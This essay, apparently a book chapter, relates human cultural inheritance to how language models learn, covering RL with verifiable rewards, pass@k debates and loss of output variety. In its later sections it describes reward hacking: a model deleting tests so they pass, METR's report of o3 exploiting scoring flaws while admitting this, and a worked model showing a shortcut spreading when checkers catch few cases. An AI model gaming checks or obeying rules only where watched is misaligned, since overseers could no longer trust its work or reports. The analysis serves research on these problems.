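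The researchers then ran a 200-game tournament with 62 people. Each game had one program and six humans, who did not know which player was the program. Among the 43 participants with at least five games, Diplodocus-High ranked first, a second version of Diplodocus third, and DORA 32nd. The margins of error are wide, and Bakhtin and colleagues say the results don't prove that Diplodocus outplays the best humans. But three expert players who judged the games without knowing the players' identities all named a Diplodocus version as the strongest program and the one they would most like to cooperate with.

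Diplodocus trains against simulated players who stick to human habits to different degrees, and it chooses its own moves with only a very small penalty for departing from human play. It uses human conventions to predict what its partners will do, but departs from those conventions when it gains by doing so.

The reason for keeping the prior here is that a signal works only if other people read it the same way, as in Mackie's account of foot-binding, where each family's best choice depended on what the others chose. The cassava story is different because a detoxified root is safe whatever the neighbours eat. A program that learns alone can rediscover methods like detoxifying cassava from results, but it cannot rediscover which of several equally good conventions people use.

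### A language model can't start from zero

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a language model it had trained using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In this method, a program compares the model's answer with the right one, or runs its code, and gives a reward of 1 or 0. The model's score on a hard American school mathematics competition rose from about 15% to over 70% during training. DeepSeek also reported that the model's written reasoning mixed languages and was often hard for people to read.

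R1-Zero's name recalls AlphaGo Zero, but the model had already learned from an enormous amount of human text. DeepSeek skipped the intermediate stage, in which developers train a pretrained model on worked examples before reinforcement learning begins.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, explain why nobody trains a language model from scratch by reinforcement learning. A Go player has at most 361 points to choose from on each move. A language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens, perhaps thousands of times in one answer. If it chose at random, it would practically never produce a sentence, let alone a correct proof, so it would have almost no rewards to learn from. Pretraining on human text makes correct answers frequent enough for the model to learn from them.

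They call this prior a double-edged sword. Nearly everything the model tries resembles human writing, and anything very different is usually nonsense and receives no reward. Training therefore strengthens successful variants of what the model already does and may seldom find a method that no human text suggests.

### New abilities or sharper old ones?

Yue and colleagues compared models before and after reward training to test whether it adds abilities. Their measure, pass@k, is the share of problems a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. With one attempt, it measures how reliable a model is, and with 256 it comes closer to measuring what the model can do at all.

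They found that the trained models did better when given few attempts, but the original models caught up and usually overtook them when given many. The table shows results for one model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 821 mathematics problems it had not trained on.

| Training steps | Solved in one attempt | Solved within 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
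| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

On 30 problems from a 2024 competition, the original model could solve 23, and a trained version could solve 19 of those 23 and no others. Lucky guesses could make the original model look better than it is, so the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to some of the hardest problems. Each model had produced at least one sound solution to most of them.

The evidence isn't uniform. On an easier set of 500 problems, several trained models solved slightly more than the original even with 256 attempts (97% against 96%). In a list of programming problems, the trained model solved one that the original had missed, but it failed several that the original had solved. Overall, reward training seems to make a model much better at using the abilities it already has but doesn't clearly add new ones. Learning from a stronger model's worked solutions did extend what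 a model could solve.

In *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) reply that improving old skills can produce a new ability. A model that gets each step right 30% of the time completes a five-step problem 0.24% of the time ($0.3^5$). If training raises its accuracy on each step to 70%, it completes the problem 17% of the time. They trained models on single operations in invented algebraic systems, which pretraining couldn't have covered, and tested them on chains of two to five operations. The models learned to solve some chains they couldn't solve before, and their success on whole chains closely tracked their accuracy on single steps.

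The two groups disagree partly about what counts as being able to do something. Wang and colleagues treat a problem as beyond a model if fewer than about 2.3% of its attempts would succeed, so the five-step problem is beyond the untrained model. But with a success rate of 0.24%, that model would probably solve the problem at least once in 1,000 attempts, so by Yue's standard it could solve it all along. The difference matters more as problems get longer. With ten steps, the untrained model would need about 170,000 attempts on average and the trained one about 35, so for practical purposes the untrained model doesn't have the procedure.

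This resembles how people combine inherited steps, and it fits the mathematical proofs described in the previous section, where each move could be old and the sequence new. It doesn't show whether reward can teach a step that the model lacked at the start. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) says that models may learn to compose skills from pretraining, but that it remains unclear how far they can learn completely new ones.

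*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) explains why a common training method teaches a model least from the problems that would extend its abilities most. The model makes a group of attempts at each problem, and training favours the attempts that score above the group's average. If all of them fail, they all score the same and the model learns nothing from that problem.

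Cai and colleagues located these problems by having the model attempt each one 256 times, showed it a teacher's solutions to 20 problems near the limit of its ability, and then resumed reinforcement learning. They repeated the cycle three times with five models. On average, the share of problems solved within 256 attempts rose by 9.8 percentage points over the original models, while ordinary reward training lowered it by 0.5 points. The gain therefore depended on a few worked examples, after which the model could practise alone. The Polar Inuit similarly regained the kayak after other Inuit showed them how to make it.

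These studies used small open models, mostly with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that much longer training, or training in which a model acts and gets feedback over many turns, might give different results. Cai and colleagues mention research in which longer, carefully controlled training expanded what models could solve. The systems that solved Erdős problems in 2026 are far larger, and nobody outside the companies that built them can say how much of their ability came from training on text and how much from reinforcement learning.

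### Lost variety

A model can lose methods while its average score rises. Suppose it solves each of two problems in 2% of its attempts. Its average chance of solving a problem is then 2% with one attempt and 99% with 256. If training raises its success rate on the first problem to 60% and lowers the rate on the second to 0.1%, the average rises to 30% for one attempt but falls to 61% for 256. Wang and colleagues think such polarisation explains Yue's results. Training maximises the average reward, so a model can lose a skill that matters for few problems if the change helps with many. They observed such losses in their own experiments, sometimes in single operations that the models had been training on.

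Korbak and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which nothing penalises departures from the prior and the best policy is to give the highest-scoring output every time. They list studies in translation, summarisation, storytelling, dialogue and programming where maximising reward made a model's output less fluent or less varied. This can happen even when the reward isn't faulty. Even if one summary is the best, people don't want a model that can write only that one.

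A small difference in reward can make a model drop its other methods. Suppose a model has three ways of solving a problem, which it uses 60%, 30% and 10% of the time, and the scorer gives the third a reward of 1.1 and the others 1. The model uses the third way 11% of the time at $\beta = 1$, 23% at $\beta = 0.1$, and almost always at $\beta = 0.01$. If the extra 0.1 is an accident of how somebody wrote the scoring program, the model has dropped two good methods for no good reason. Clarke and Heyes's question about why copying should favour good hammers applies here too.

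Adding a penalty doesn't guarantee that the model keeps its variety. Yue and colleagues tried one with $\beta = 0.001$ and found that the model did no better with one attempt and much worse with 128. But a penalty that weak hardly tests the idea, since by Korbak's formula a reward difference of 1 would multiply an output's odds by a number with more than 400 digits. They also made a trained model choose its words more randomly until its output was as varied as the original's, but it still solved fewer problems, so a preference for safe wording doesn't fully explain the missing methods.

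A human population that loses variety has trouble when conditions change, as in Morgan's experiment. Developers can guard against this by keeping a copy of the original pretrained model, but villagers who drop a recipe have no copy to go back to.

### Limits that nobody wrote down

People usually leave out most of the conditions when they ask for something. A manager who asks a programmer to make a set of tests pass doesn't add that she mustn't delete them. Almost all programmers know this, so the text they write contains few examples of deleting tests to make them pass, and a pretrained model will rarely do it. But a program that rewards passing tests leaves out the condition too. If deleting a test earns a reward 1 higher than failing it, then, as in the first example in this section, a habit with a prior of 1% can become the usual method.

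There is evidence of something like this in finished models. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that OpenAI's model o3 exploited flaws in the scoring in about 30% of its runs on one set of research tasks, and in fewer than 1% on a broader set. METR suspected the difference arose because o3 could see the scoring program in the first set. When METR asked o3 about one such solution ten times, it said every time that it hadn't done what the user intended.

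The model had learned the human norm and could state it, but broke it anyway. A fishing technique, by contrast, is lost when nobody knows it any more. METR tested models after all their training, so its results don't show how much of this behaviour came from reward and how much was already there, since the human text that models learn from also describes cheating. A proper test would run the same tasks on one model before and after reinforcement learning, and again with penalties of different strengths.

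Where no program can check the answer, people's ratings often supply the reward, usually through a second model that learns to predict them. This replaces the accumulated habits of everybody who wrote the text with the judgment of a few people. Korbak and colleagues report that raters agreed with one another only 68% of the time in one large project and 72% in a second. They agreed with the researchers 77% of the time in the first project and 63% in a third. Most such projects recruited their raters in the United States alone or in the United States and Southeast Asia. Raters also judge what they can see in a few minutes, so Singh's theory predicts that answers will become more convincing quickly and improve more slowly in whatever takes longer to check.

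### Keeping inherited norms on purpose

A developer can write down some of the unwritten conditions. Korbak and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that must never swear. The ideal version gives every sentence containing a curse a probability of zero and keeps the relative probabilities of the rest unchanged, so the model obeys the rule without losing its other habits. This only helps with conditions that somebody can recognise and has thought of before a model breaks them.

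Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which the company published in January 2026 and uses in training, includes a more general rule. Claude should keep a very strong default towards acting in conventional, expected ways, and above all should respect basic norms that most people share, such as those against lying and exploitation. Claude may reach unusual conclusions when it discusses ethics, but if its reasoning leads to an action that seriously conflicts with those norms, it should take this as a sign that the reasoning has gone wrong, however persuasive it seems. The constitution also asks Claude to act like a good newcomer, with respect for things it has inherited and couldn't replace.

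This is very close to Henrich's case for deference, in which the Tukanoan mother also has a persuasive argument and no way to see what is wrong with it. But the constitution mostly has the model defer to norms whose reasons people can give, whereas Henrich's examples are opaque. It also explains to the model why it should defer, as O'Madagain and Tomasello would recommend for someone who will have to apply a norm in situations its authors never saw.

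A default also has to hold up when breaking it is rewarded. Suppose the shortcut again has a prior of 1% and an advantage of 1, with $\beta = 0.1$, and the developer deducts 2 every time a checker catches the model using it. If the checker catches half the cases, the expected advantage is zero and the shortcut stays at 1%. If it catches 30%, the trained model uses the shortcut 36% of the time, and if it catches 10%, 97% of the time. As with the critical social learners, the outcome depends mostly on how often someone notices. A constitution may improve a checker by specifying what to look for, but a model under strong pressure to score well could still learn to follow the document only where somebody is checking.

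David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo Zero, and Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that systems have learned nearly all they can from human data in mathematics, programming and science. New theorems and technologies, they say, are by definition not in that data. They also warn that a system that imitates human reasoning inherits its mistakes. For example, a model trained on the thinking of 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits. They say a system must instead act in the world, observe the results and learn from them. If experts judge its proposals in advance, it can't discover better methods that the experts fail to appreciate.

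The history of scurvy supports Silver and Sutton, since experiments on guinea pigs corrected the expert doctors who had approved of lime juice. The history of Go supports them too. They also see advantages for safety. A system that learns continually could notice that its behaviour worries people and change it, and real experiments take time, which limits how fast such a system could improve. They acknowledge that systems pursuing long-term goals by themselves would give people fewer chances to step in.

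Their argument is much weaker when the results that matter come late. Silver and Sutton suggest that people could report how a cake tastes, so that an assistant learns to give better recipes from those reports instead of from an expert's opinion of the recipe. That would work for cake, but an assistant that improved Tukanoan cassava bread in the same way might drop any washing that didn't affect the flavour. It would keep the two-day wait, because people like the sour taste, and people would still report that the bread was good.
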